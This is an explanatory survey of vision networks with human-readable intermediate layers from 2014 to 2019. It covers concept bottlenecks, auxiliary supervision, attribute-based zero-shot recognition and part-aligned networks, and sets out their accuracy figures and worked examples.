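# Deep vision networks with named intermediate outputs, 2014–2019

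## What a named intermediate layer is and the three ways to wire one

A deep vision network is a program that turns an image into an answer, such as the species of a bird or the angle of a steering wheel, through a long series of simple numerical steps. Its designers supply many images with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match. In an end-to-end network, nobody specifies what the quantities computed between image and answer should represent, and most have no meaning that a person could put into words.

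Between 2014 and 2019, several research groups built vision systems that kept some of those quantities readable. Before giving its answer, each system had to output values with human names, such as "striped", "wears glasses", "left elbow", "asphalt" or "distance to the car ahead". An attribute is a visual property with a name, such as "striped". A concept is any named quantity that a network learns to output on its way to the answer, including attributes, body parts, materials, words and distances. A named layer is a stage whose outputs each stand for one concept.

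A person can check a named output against the image, so a network gets two scores. Task accuracy is how often the final answer is right, and concept accuracy is how often the named outputs are right. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A person can also overwrite a wrong concept and recompute the answer, which is called an intervention. Whether an intervention can change the answer depends on how the designers connected the named layer to the rest of the network.

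### Convolutional networks, pretraining and fine-tuning

A computer stores a colour image as a block of numbers, width by height by three, with one value each for red, green and blue at every point. A convolutional network processes this block with filters. Erdem, in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses the standard small example of a 32×32×3 image and a 5×5×3 filter, which has 75 weights. The filter slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the 75 image values underneath and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a reddish edge. The filter fits in 28×28 positions, so the result is a 28×28 grid of numbers, called a channel. A layer applies many filters and stacks their channels into a new block, which the next layer processes in much the same way.

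Other simple operations between the layers set negative values to zero or apply max pooling, which shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last few layers are usually fully connected, so each output depends on every value in the previous layer. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied a network typical of the time, with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. The last convolutional layer had 256 channels on a 6×6 grid.

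They also checked whether single channels in that fifth layer each detect one kind of object. A few nearly do, but for most classes the network needs several channels responding together to tell the class from others. Each channel in an ordinary trained network therefore can't simply be given a name, and a network has to be trained specifically to produce named outputs.

That takes labels, and images with attribute labels are scarce. The 2011 Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which is used to compare many of the designs in this field, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes. ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, had about 1.28 million training images in its 2012 challenge, but each has only a class label such as "tabby cat". A large network trained on CUB alone would tend to memorise the photographs and fail on new ones.

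The usual remedy is to pretrain the network on a task with plenty of data, most often ImageNet classification, and then fine-tune it by continuing training on the small dataset. Agrawal and colleagues replace the final classification layer, which is useless for the new task, with one that has random weights. They then continue training, starting at a tenth of the original learning rate so that the early updates do not damage what the network has already learned. On a collection of scene photographs with 397 classes, their network reached 35.7% accuracy when trained from random weights, 48.4% with pretrained features and no fine-tuning, and 52.2% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the fully connected layers gave 51.6%. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) had already used the same two stages to find objects in images, and conjectured that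 they would suit many other tasks where data are scarce.

Designers can also freeze the copied layers, leaving their weights unchanged while the rest of the network learns. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, copied the lower layers of a trained eight-layer network, froze them, and retrained the upper layers from scratch on the same task. Accuracy held when they cut the network after the first or second layer, but fell when they cut it after the fourth or fifth. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and the upper ones could not recover that fit alone. The drop disappeared when all layers were free to learn. Inserting a named layer into the middle of a trained network presumably carries the same risk if the lower part stays frozen.

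### Scores for concepts and for pixels

Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare concept. If 5% of birds have red wings, a network that always outputs "no red wing" is right 95% of the time. Average precision (AP) avoids this problem by scoring how well the network ranks images. Suppose a network sorts six photographs by its confidence in "red wing", and those in places 1, 3 and 6 actually show one. Precision at a given place is the share of photographs up to and including that place that show a red wing. It is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6 at these three places, and AP is the average, about 0.72. A perfect ranking would score 1. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they interpolate between these points.

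Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over concepts or classes. If "hooked beak" has an AP of 0.50, the mAP over the two concepts is 0.61. The mean can hide large differences between classes. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) reported an mAP of 77.2% over 20 kinds of object, with an AP of 92.0% for people and 48.4% for bottles. A named layer's mAP therefore doesn't show how well the layer predicts the one concept that a given answer depends on.

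Some systems label every pixel with a class, such as road, pavement or pedestrian. They are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for one class is the number of pixels with that label in both the network's output and the ground truth, divided by the number with it in at least one of the two. For example, suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels 10 pixels as pedestrian, 5 of them correctly, and the rest as road. For pedestrians, the intersection is 5 and the union is 15, so the IoU is 0.33. For road, the intersection is 85 and the union is 95, so the IoU is 0.89. The mIoU is the average of the two, 0.61, although 90% of the pixels are labelled correctly. Small classes count as much as large ones, which matters when the small class is pedestrians.

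### From attribute pipelines to learned features

Named intermediate outputs are older than deep vision networks. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used a table of 50 animal classes and 85 attributes to recognise animals for which their system had no training images. The system predicted attributes from the picture and looked for the class whose description matched. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, tested whether two photographs show the same person. They computed hand-designed features of colour and edges, fed them to 65 separate attribute classifiers ("goatee", "eyeglasses", "round jaw"), and used a final classifier to compare the two lists of scores. This gave 83.62% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face pairs, and 85.29%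 once they added classifiers for resemblance to particular reference people; both figures beat every earlier method. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) reported 99.15% on the same benchmark with features that a deep network had learned from people's identities, about level with the 99.20% that Kumar and colleagues had measured for human judges. On the bird dataset CUB, Razavian and colleagues reported 61.8% using a simple classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 17.3% for an older method that used hand-designed shape and colour features. On average, the same network features also predicted attributes of people, such as their clothing, better than systems built for that purpose.

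By 2014, a designer who wanted a named layer had to justify it against a strong alternative without one. The obvious step was to put the named layer inside a deep network, so that both the concepts and the answer could use learned features.

### Three wirings

Here, x is the image, h is the set of features the network computes from it, c is the list of predicted concepts, and y is the predicted answer.

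In a **bottleneck**, one part of the network, g, turns the image into concepts, and another part, f, turns the concepts into the answer:

y = f(g(x))

In this design, f receives only the predicted concept values. Two photographs with the same values get the same answer, however different they look, so the list of concepts has to be rich enough for the task. If two species share every attribute on the list, no amount of training will let the model tell them apart from those attributes alone. The 2009 face system was almost a pure bottleneck, but besides the trait scores, its final classifier received six numbers describing head pose and image quality, because they helped slightly.

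In **auxiliary supervision**, concepts and answer are two separate outputs computed from the same features. With a for the part that predicts concepts and t for the part that predicts the answer:

c = a(h), y = t(h)

Training lowers a single number, the loss, which adds up the errors on both:

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

The designer chooses λ. At zero, this is an ordinary end-to-end network; a larger value pushes the shared features towards ones from which the concepts are easy to predict. Designers hope that these features also help with the task, for instance because a network that has to predict the wing colour depends less on the background. The same loss can also train a bottleneck, so the loss alone does not determine which wiring a system has. In auxiliary supervision there is no path from c to y, so deleting the concept outputs after training would leave every answer unchanged.

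With a **side channel**, the answer depends on the concepts and on the features as well:

y = f(h, c)

This removes the bottleneck's limit, because f can use whatever the list of concepts leaves out. It also weakens the claim that the concepts explain the answer. When the network computes c from h, the concepts add no information that h lacks, and one can't tell from the formula whether training will give them a large role or hardly any.

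### One wrong wing in each wiring

The distinction follows *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts designs by what a person can achieve by correcting a concept. For example, a network is given a photograph of a male scarlet tanager, which has a red body and black wings. It wrongly outputs 0.9 for "red wing" and answers "summer tanager", a species whose male is red all over. A birdwatcher sees the mistake and sets "red wing" to 0. The numbers that follow are invented, but a simple final layer does this kind of arithmetic.

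If the bottleneck scores summer tanager as 3 × (red wing) and scarlet tanager as 3 × (1 − red wing), correcting "red wing" from 0.9 to 0 changes the scores from 2.7 and 0.3 to 0 and 3. Both species have red breasts, so that concept cancels out. The answer changes to scarlet tanager because it is computed only from the bottleneck's values, including the corrected one. If f gave wing colour little weight, other concepts could outweigh it and the answer could stay the same. The correction does what the birdwatcher intends only if "red wing" carries only information about wing colour. Any other information in that output that the answer uses is called leakage.

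Under auxiliary supervision, the species score comes from h alone. The birdwatcher can set "red wing" to 0, 1 or 500, and the network still predicts "summer tanager". Setting it to 0 makes the displayed outputs contradictory, because male summer tanagers have red wings. The correction could still serve as a label for later training, which might improve the features.

With a side channel, whether correcting a concept changes the answer depends on the weights. Suppose the features contribute 2.5 to summer tanager and 1.0 to scarlet tanager, and the concept adds its value to summer tanager and one minus its value to scarlet tanager. Correcting the concept from 0.9 to 0 changes the scores from 3.4 and 1.1 to 2.5 and 2.0. The network still wrongly answers summer tanager, because the features still contain whatever made the wing look red. If they had contributed 1.5 to summer tanager instead of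 2.5, the same correction would have changed the answer to scarlet tanager. The birdwatcher has changed only one of the two routes by which wing colour affects the answer, so an unchanged answer does not show that wing colour is irrelevant.

A design's wiring therefore limits what its names can be used for, regardless of its accuracy. The families of designs from 2014 to 2019 divide roughly as follows, though most include some variation.

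| Family of designs | Named outputs | Usual wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising classes without training images | Attributes | Bottleneck |
| Networks aligned to body parts and pose | Part positions | Side channel |
| Face and pedestrian recognition with extra targets | Attributes | Auxiliary supervision |
| Captioning and question answering from predicted words | Words | Bottleneck or side channel |
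| Street-scene segmentation | Parts and materials | Bottleneck |
| Scene judgement and image retrieval | Attributes or sentences | Bottleneck |
| Medical diagnosis | Tissue maps or clinical findings | Bottleneck, sometimes with a side channel |
| Driving and robot control | Distances, angles or maps | Mostly bottleneck |
| Question answering with assembled modules | Steps of a program | Side channel |
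| Symbolic scene descriptions with executable programs | Objects and their attributes | Bottleneck |

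## Attribute layers for recognising classes without training images

In 2009, Lampert and colleagues built an animal recogniser that had to name species for which it had no training photographs, a task called zero-shot recognition. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it needs example images to set its weights for each class. A written description can replace the examples if the system can already detect the properties described.

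Researchers split a dataset's classes into seen classes, which supply the training images, and unseen classes, which appear only in the test. A table lists the attributes of every class, so adding a class requires a new row but no new photographs. Animals with Attributes (AWA), the dataset that came with the 2009 system, has 40 seen and 10 unseen animals, and ten students filled in its table. The bird dataset CUB is usually divided into 150 seen and 50 unseen species.

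### Direct attribute prediction

The 2009 method, direct attribute prediction (DAP), trains one classifier for each attribute. The labels come from the table, so every photograph of a tiger is a positive example of "striped". Given a new photograph x, the classifier for attribute m outputs a probability that the attribute is present. DAP then gives each unseen class y a score by multiplying over all M attributes:

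score(y) = ∏ₘ p(aₘ = aₘ(y) | x) / p(aₘ = aₘ(y))

Here aₘ(y) is the table's entry for the class, 1 or 0. The numerator is the probability that the photograph matches this entry. The denominator is the share of seen classes with the same entry, so a match on a rare attribute counts for more than a match on a common one. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

Suppose the unseen classes are zebra and seal, and the photograph shows a zebra whose stripes are hard to see in tall grass. The numbers are invented.

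| | Striped | Hooves | Lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (table) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seal (table) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability from the photograph | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If half of the seen classes have each attribute, the denominators are the same for both animals and we can ignore them. Zebra scores 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126, and seal scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024. Zebra is the right answer, even though the classifier got "striped" wrong. But because the probabilities are multiplied, one confident mistake can outweigh several correct attributes. If the classifier had output 0.01 for "striped", zebra would have scored 0.006 and seal 0.030.

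DAP is the purest form of bottleneck because a fixed table with no trained weights maps the concepts to the answer. A person who notices the stripes can set "striped" to 1, which reduces the seal's score to zero and corrects the answer.

### When the attribute classifiers are unreliable

DAP uses every attribute probability as given, even when the classifier that produced it is poor. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, argue that attributes are often harder to learn than the objects that have them. If all the furry animals in the training set are also brown, a classifier meant to detect fur may learn to detect brown instead. The same attribute can also look very different on different things, such as a bumpy road and a bumpy rash. And a photograph may not show every attribute that the table lists for its class. Many photographs of people, for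 example, don't show their hands.

Their remedy uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort an image through yes-or-no tests, such as whether the output for "grey" exceeds a threshold. They grow the trees from the rows of the table because they have no images of the unseen classes. They also set aside some images of seen classes to measure how often each attribute classifier errs. If the "grey" classifier responds to only 60% of grey things, 60% of "elephant" goes down the "yes" branch and 40% down the "no" branch. A classifier that can't separate grey from non-grey images sends the same share of every class down each branch, so the procedure never selects it.

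With hand-made image features, Jayaraman and Grauman's method raised accuracy on AWA from DAP's 40.5% to 43.0%. Accuracy rose from 18.1% to 26.0% on aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, and from 52.5% to 56.2% on ten unseen kinds of scene from the SUN dataset. They also tested a version that used error rates measured on images of the unseen classes, which no real system would have. It reached 54.2% on AWA. The 11-point gap between the two versions suggests that attribute classifiers make different mistakes on new classes than on familiar ones. If so, high concept accuracy on seen classes is weak evidence that the outputs will still match their names on an unseen class.

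### Deep attribute networks and deep features

*Deep Attribute Networks* (Chung, Seo and colleagues, 2012) was an early attempt to learn image features as well as attributes. It used a deep belief network, an older design whose layers are trained one after another, the lowest without labels. For each face, the network received ten 20×20-pixel patches, nine centred on points such as the eyes and one showing the whole face. Its top layer had 36 outputs, including "mustache" and "wearing glasses".

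Chung and colleagues measured the network's 36 attribute outputs by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher output than a random image without it. Chance is 50%. Their network averaged 86%, compared with 84% and 82% for classifiers using two kinds of hand-designed features. A second classifier then used the 36 outputs to decide whether two photographs show the same person. It was right 81.7% of the time, slightly less than the 83.6% Kumar and colleagues achieved with 65 attributes. When Chung and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with attribute labels from human annotators, accuracy rose to 93.4%. Errors in the predicted attributes therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Even a perfect attribute layer would have left accuracy well below human performance on this benchmark, presumably because 36 attributes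 leave out much of what distinguishes faces.

They did not test unseen classes, and convolutional networks soon replaced deep belief networks. In *Multi-label Object Attribute Classification using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Banik, Lauri and Frintrop (2018) reused the name "Deep Attribute Network" for an object-recognition network that they fine-tuned to output attributes.

The simpler route to zero-shot recognition was to keep DAP's formula and train its attribute classifiers on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Zero-Shot Learning* on 72 unseen kinds of scene from SUN. DAP's accuracy rose from 22.1% with the original hand-made features to 38.9% with the deep ones.

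### Scoring classes without predicting attributes

DAP trains its classifiers to get attributes right, although the task is to get classes right. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015), in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, trained for the class directly. Their method, attribute label embedding (ALE), uses a compatibility function, which measures how well an image x fits a class y:

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

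θ(x) is the list of image features, φ(y) is the class's row in the attribute table, and W is a grid of weights with one row per feature and one column per attribute. Only W is learned. One can carry out the multiplication in two steps:

a(x) = θ(x)ᵀ W

F(x, y) = a₁(x)φ₁(y) + a₂(x)φ₂(y) + … + a_E(x)φ_E(y)

The first step turns the image into E numbers, one for each attribute. The second step weights these numbers by the class's description and sums them. To recognise an unseen class, the system keeps W and replaces φ(y) with the new class's row.

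So far this looks like attribute prediction, and the difference lies in the training. For a photograph of class y and a wrong class y′, the basic loss is

max(0, 1 + F(x, y′) − F(x, y))

This is zero once the right class leads by at least 1. Otherwise, the procedure changes W by a small multiple of

θ(x) [φ(y) − φ(y′)]ᵀ

The bracketed term is zero for every attribute that the two classes share. If the system mistakes a zebra for a horse, the update changes the weights for "striped" but not those for "hooves", even if the predicted value for "hooves" was wrong. The loss does not compare individual attribute values with their entries in the table.

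Suppose zebra (1, 1, 0) and dolphin (0, 0, 1) are seen classes, with the same three attributes as before. For a photograph of a zebra, the attribute numbers (1, 1, 0) give zebra a score of 2 and dolphin a score of 0. The numbers (−3, 5, 0) give the same scores, even though the value for "striped" is strongly negative. Both have a loss of zero, so training does not favour the first.

Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, who still used hand-crafted features, found that a method can recognise classes better while predicting individual attributes worse. On CUB, ALE correctly classified 26.9% of the images of unseen bird species and DAP only 12.3%, but ALE's average AUC for single attributes was lower, at 59.4% against 64.8%. On AWA, ALE's class accuracy was 48.5% against DAP's 41.0%, and both had an average attribute AUC of 72.7%. Some of ALE's attributes on AWA had an AUC below 50%, which is worse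 than guessing. They conclude that the learned attributes should still be interpretable, which seems fair for many of those on AWA but doubtful for CUB. They also compressed CUB's 312 attributes into 25 numerical mixtures and found about the same class accuracy. The method evidently benefits from information about which classes resemble each other, and unnamed mixtures can supply it.

ALE still has a bottleneck structure, since F depends on the image only through a(x), but that alone doesn't ensure that each value in a(x) measures the attribute it is named after. A birdwatcher who wants to correct "red wing" would not know what value to enter, because training never tied that number to a scale on which 0 means absent and 1 means present.

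Other methods use the same function but different losses. ALE gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed and colleagues, 2014) uses structured joint embedding (SJE), which corrects only the highest-scoring wrong class at each step. ESZSL (Romera-Paredes and Torr, 2015) uses a squared error, which gives a single formula for the best W.

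The table below gives percentage accuracy on unseen classes for hand-made features and for two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Guessing would score 10% on AWA and 2% on CUB. *Semantically Consistent Regularization for Zero-Shot Recognition* (Morgado and Vasconcelos, 2017) collected the DAP results for deep features from other papers, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

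| Image features | DAP, AWA | SJE, AWA | DAP, CUB | SJE, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 41.0 | 42.3 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 45.3 | 61.9 | 16.9 | 40.3 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 59.5 | 66.7 | 36.6 | 50.1 |

Much of the progress in zero-shot recognition during these years came from better image features. On CUB, they raised SJE's accuracy by 31 points with the same attribute table. DAP also gained from them.

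### Training for classes and attributes together

Morgado and Vasconcelos worked out when it matters that a compatibility function does not constrain individual attributes. CUB has 312 attributes but only 150 seen classes. The loss depends on the attribute outputs only through the 150 class scores, so at least 162 independent combinations of attributes get no training signal. This does no harm if the unseen classes differ from each other in the combinations that the seen classes cover. If they differ in the others, the prediction depends on combinations that training never adjusted. DAP, by contrast, trains every attribute but ignores how attributes occur together, for example that animals with wings seldom live in water.

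Their method, SCoRe, combines the two in one loss:

L = L_class + λ · L_attribute + (β/2) Σ_y ‖w_y − φ(y)‖²

L_class is the error on the seen classes, and L_attribute is the error on the individual attributes. In the last term, w_y is the set of attribute weights for class y. These weights can adapt to the data, but the term penalises their distance from the class's row in the table. A very large λ gives separate attribute prediction, as in DAP. Setting λ to zero and making β very large gives a compatibility function with a fixed table.

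All three versions use the same fine-tuned networks, so the comparison is fair. With GoogLeNet on CUB, separate attribute prediction reached 37.5%, the compatibility function 57.1% and SCoRe 58.4%. On AWA the figures were 68.9%, 76.3% and 78.3%. Most of the gain over DAP-style training therefore came from training on classes. Supervising the attributes as well added one or two points with GoogLeNet, and nearly five on AWA with the larger VGG19.

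Morgado and Vasconcelos also tested this explanation by measuring how far the descriptions of unseen classes lie outside the combinations that the seen classes cover. The distance was smallest for CUB, larger for AWA and largest for a dataset of plankton images. The benefit of the attribute loss increased in the same order, which supports the explanation. However, they report only class accuracies, which don't show how much more often SCoRe's named outputs were right.

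### The same features and corrected test classes

By 2017 it had become hard to compare methods, because papers used different features, test classes and ways of computing accuracy. Xian and colleagues also found that many of the supposedly unseen test classes were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes on which researchers pretrain their networks, so the networks had already learned features for them from many labelled photographs. The overlap included six of AWA's ten test animals (the leopard and the hippopotamus among them), seven of the twelve test classes in aPY, six of 72 in SUN and one of 50 in CUB.

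Xian and colleagues chose new test classes that don't occur in the ImageNet training set. They gave every method the same features from one pretrained network, ResNet-101, and averaged accuracy over classes so that animals with many photographs would not dominate. Because copyright prevented the release of the original AWA images, they also collected AWA2, which contains 37,322 freely licensed photographs of the same 50 animal classes.

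On the original AWA photographs, DAP's accuracy fell from 57.1% with the old test classes to 44.1% with the new ones, and ALE's fell from 78.6% to 59.9%. The method that had the highest accuracy on AWA, 80.6%, fell to 53.0%. On CUB, where there was hardly any overlap, DAP and ALE changed by only about two points. The AWA results with deep features in the previous table, and those for SCoRe, come from the old test classes, so they are probably too high.

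The next table gives the results with the new test classes, in per cent. In the "alone" columns, the system chooses only among unseen classes. In the "mixed" columns, it chooses among all classes, with separate figures for photographs of unseen and seen classes.

| Method | CUB, unseen alone | CUB mixed, unseen | CUB mixed, seen | AWA2, unseen alone | AWA2 mixed, unseen | AWA2 mixed, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
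| DAP | 40.0 | 1.7 | 67.9 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 84.7 |
| ALE | 54.9 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 14.0 | 81.8 |
| SJE | 53.9 | 23.5 | 59.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 | 73.9 |
| ESZSL | 53.9 | 12.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 5.9 | 77.8 |

When tested only on unseen classes, the compatibility functions scored 12 to 16 points higher than DAP on both datasets. They also scored clearly higher on SUN. On aPY, which has the fewest classes, their lead was at most six points, and SJE scored slightly lower than DAP.

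*A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) argues that using a single division of each dataset into seen and unseen classes is unreliable, because the result depends on how closely the unseen classes resemble the seen ones. It proposes averaging results over five random divisions.

### Seen and unseen classes together

The mixed columns show results for generalised zero-shot recognition, which is the more realistic test. For example, nobody knows in advance whether the next animal photographed by a camera in a nature reserve will belong to a new species. Every method in the table does much worse on unseen classes in this test, and DAP fails almost completely. On AWA2, it assigned practically every photograph of an unseen animal to the wrong class.

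Yet DAP recognised the seen animals better than the three compatibility functions did, with 84.7% accuracy. The attribute layer and the table must therefore hold enough information to tell 50 animals apart, and the failure must involve new combinations of attributes. One likely reason is that every photograph of a class gets the same attribute labels, so a classifier for "hooves" can do well in training by learning which of the 40 seen animals have hooves, without learning what a hoof looks like. An unseen animal then tends to get the whole attribute list of the seen animal it most resembles, and the table returns that animal's name. This would also explain the gap that Jayaraman and Grauman found between error rates on seen and unseen classes.

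Some systems first decide whether an image shows a new class. Xian and colleagues tested this step with a method that matches images to word vectors, lists of numbers derived from how words occur in text. The step raised accuracy on unseen animals in AWA2 from 0.5% to 8.7%, but lowered it on unseen birds in CUB from 7.2% to 4.7%.

### From attribute tables to text

The need for attribute tables also limits the number of classes. Nobody had made one for the roughly 21,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection, so Xian and colleagues had to leave DAP out of their test on it and use word vectors for φ(y) in the other methods. The best of nine methods classified just under 1% of images correctly when choosing among the roughly 20,000 classes outside the pretraining set. Where a table did exist, attributes worked better than word vectors. In experiments by Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, ALE's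 accuracy on CUB was 26.9% with attributes and 16.8% with word vectors.

Vision-language models have since moved further from attribute tables. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, also scores a class by multiplying an image vector with a class vector, but it computes the class vector from a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". It learned to compute both vectors by training on several hundred million images with text from the web. Users can describe a new class in their own words, but neither vector has named positions that a person could check or correct. "Zero-shot" also means something weaker for CLIP than it did for AWA, because the user supplies no labelled examples but the model has very probably been trained on pictures of zebras.

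## Networks aligned to body parts and pose

Most attribute predictors for zero-shot recognition used features of the whole image, which are poorly suited to detecting something as small as a pair of glasses. In a full-length photograph, glasses cover very few pixels, and turning the head changes far more of the image than removing the glasses. A network trained on images of whole people has to learn what glasses look like from the front, in profile and half hidden by hair, often from only a few examples of each.

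In *PANDA*, Zhang, Paluri and colleagues (2013) conjectured that even a dataset as large as ImageNet was too small for a convolutional network to learn to discount pose by itself. Their system therefore finds body parts first, then learns separate features for each.

### How PANDA works

PANDA uses 150 poselets, each of which detects one piece of the body in one pose, such as a head and shoulders seen from the left. Earlier researchers built poselets by marking key points (eyes, shoulders, hips) on photographs and grouping the examples in which these points had a similar layout.

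1. The poselets search the photograph. Where one responds, the system cuts out that patch and resizes it to 64×64 pixels.
2. Each poselet has its own small convolutional network, which learns to predict all the attributes from such patches. Because every patch for a given poselet shows roughly the same pose, glasses appear in roughly the same place.
3. The system takes 576 numbers from a late layer of each network. A poselet that found nothing contributes 576 zeros. All the poselets together give 150 × 576 = 86,400 numbers.
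4. A larger network, pretrained on ImageNet, computes features of the whole person, in case the poselets miss something.
5. A linear classifier for each attribute takes both sets of features and outputs a score for, say, "wears glasses".

The main test used the Berkeley Attributes of People dataset, which has 4,013 training photographs, 4,022 test photographs and nine attributes. *Attribute And-Or Grammar for Joint Parsing of Human Attributes, Part and Pose* (2016) reports that about a third of the photographs are labelled "unknown" for any given attribute, mostly because the relevant body part is not visible. The part networks badly overfitted this small training set, so Zhang and colleagues collected photographs of another 24,963 people from Facebook and trained the part networks on about 17,500 of them.

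They then tested the components separately. The figures are average precision in per cent.

| System | Mean over nine attributes | Glasses | Shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the whole person | 58.11 | 30.74 | 35.05 |
| ImageNet features of the whole person | 67.49 | 31.29 | 80.66 |
| Poselets with hand-designed features | 58.62 | 44.24 | 36.71 |
| Poselets with part networks | 69.15 | 76.25 | 43.71 |
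| PANDA (part networks and ImageNet features) | 78.98 | 69.95 | 79.08 |

For glasses, PANDA more than doubled the score of either whole-person network, and the part networks alone scored higher still. The result for shorts instead reflects missing labels. The Facebook photographs had no labels for shorts, jeans, long trousers or T-shirts, so the part networks never learned these attributes, and the ImageNet features made up for most of the gap. The ten-point gain from combining the part networks with the ImageNet features is therefore partly due to missing labels as well as to pose.

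Alignment only partly solved the problem of pose. PANDA's average precision for glasses was 77.09% on people facing the camera but 37.06% on people in profile.

### Which outputs have names

PANDA's named attributes are its final outputs. Its 86,400 part features are unnamed, and although one can tell which poselet produced each block of 576 numbers, one can't tell what any single number measures. The only intermediate values a person can interpret are the positions where the system found each part.

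If c is the position of a part and φ is the network that computes its features, the design is roughly

y = f(φ(patch of x at c), h)

where h stands for the whole-person features. This is a side channel, and a wide one, because c only selects which pixels φ receives. A person who sees that the "head" box has landed on a handbag can move it to the head and recompute the answer. But if the box is in the right place and the network still misses the glasses, there is no intermediate value for "glasses" to correct.

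### Bird parts

Bird species often differ only in small details. CUB marks 15 points on each bird, such as the beak, crown and left wing, so designers could train detectors for parts with ordinary names. Zhang, Donahue and colleagues (2014), in *Part-based R-CNNs for Fine-grained Category Detection*, used two parts, the head and the body. Their system scores many candidate windows with separate detectors for the bird, head and body, and chooses a combination in which the parts lie inside the bird and in plausible places. A classifier then receives deep features from all three windows.

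When the system was given a box around the bird, it identified 68.3% of species correctly using features of the whole bird alone, and adding features of the two parts raised this to 76.4%. With hand-annotated part boxes in both training and testing, accuracy was 82.0%. Using these boxes is close to correcting every predicted part position, so the difference suggests that location errors lowered accuracy by between five and six points. Without the box around the bird, accuracy was 73.9%, even though the predicted head overlapped sufficiently with the annotated one in only 61% of images. Accuracy probably stayed high because a slightly misplaced window still contains most of the head, and deep features change little under small shifts.

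In that system, errors in the species never reach the part detectors, so they cannot improve them. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep LAC*, trained localisation, alignment and classification as one network. The first stage predicts a box L around the head or body. The second rotates and scales the patch to match one of 60 templates, and the third predicts the species. The search for the best match gives the training procedure no direct way to adjust L, so Lin and colleagues multiply the aligned patch by a ratio:

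P(L) = [E(L) / E(L₀)] × patch

E is the alignment score and L₀ is the box the network has just predicted. In the forward pass, L equals L₀, so the ratio is 1 and the patch is unchanged. During backpropagation, E(L₀) is treated as a constant but E(L) still depends on the box, so an error in the predicted species can shift the box. The shift is larger when the alignment score is poor.

For heads alone, accuracy was 67.8% with localisation, 70.0% with alignment added and 72.0% with this feedback. The boxes also became more accurate, probably because the loss penalises their distance from the annotated ones as well as the species error. Without that penalty, the species error could move the "head" box towards whatever region classifies best, and the name would no longer fit. Using head, body and whole image together gave 80.3% classification accuracy, compared with 65.0% for the whole image alone.

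A body part can be located correctly and still contribute little to identifying the species. Lin and colleagues' network located the body correctly in 96% of images, but body features alone identified the species only 52.7% of the time. The network located the head correctly in 74% of images, and head features alone identified the species 72.0% of the time.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2015), in *Part-Stacked CNN for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, used all 15 points and wanted the parts to explain the network's answer. Their network predicts each point's position and crops a small square around it from a shared grid of features. Accuracy was 69.1% without parts and 76.2% with either eight or fifteen. The crown alone gave 57%, while the beak alone, which the network located almost as well, gave 10%.

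The explanation is a visual manual. For the predicted species and each similar one, the system lists the parts that most help to tell the two apart, with example patches. A user learns that ring-billed and California gulls differ at the beak, but has to work out the difference from the pictures. The parts are chosen by analyzing the dataset, so the manual doesn't establish which part decided the answer for a given photograph.

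These readable positions did not make Part-Stacked CNN more accurate than methods without named parts. Huang and colleagues list 74.9% accuracy for a method that needs no part annotations and 77.2% for a bilinear network, which combines two streams of features without assigning either to a named part. Both methods also received a box around the bird.

### Parts and deeper networks

PANDA's whole-person networks were weak baselines because one was trained on fairly few photographs and the other used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning. Gkioxari, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Actions and Attributes from Wholes and Parts*, repeated the comparison with networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for the task. They also replaced the old poselets with 30 deep-feature detectors for heads, torsos and legs. For each person, the system keeps the best head, torso and leg detections and passes their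 features, along with those of the whole person, to a linear classifier.

The figures are again average precision on the Berkeley test photographs. The versions with parts also used the part boxes in fine-tuning.

| Network | Mean, no parts | Mean, with parts | Glasses, no parts | Glasses, with parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 79.1 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 72.5 |
| 16 layers | 88.4 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

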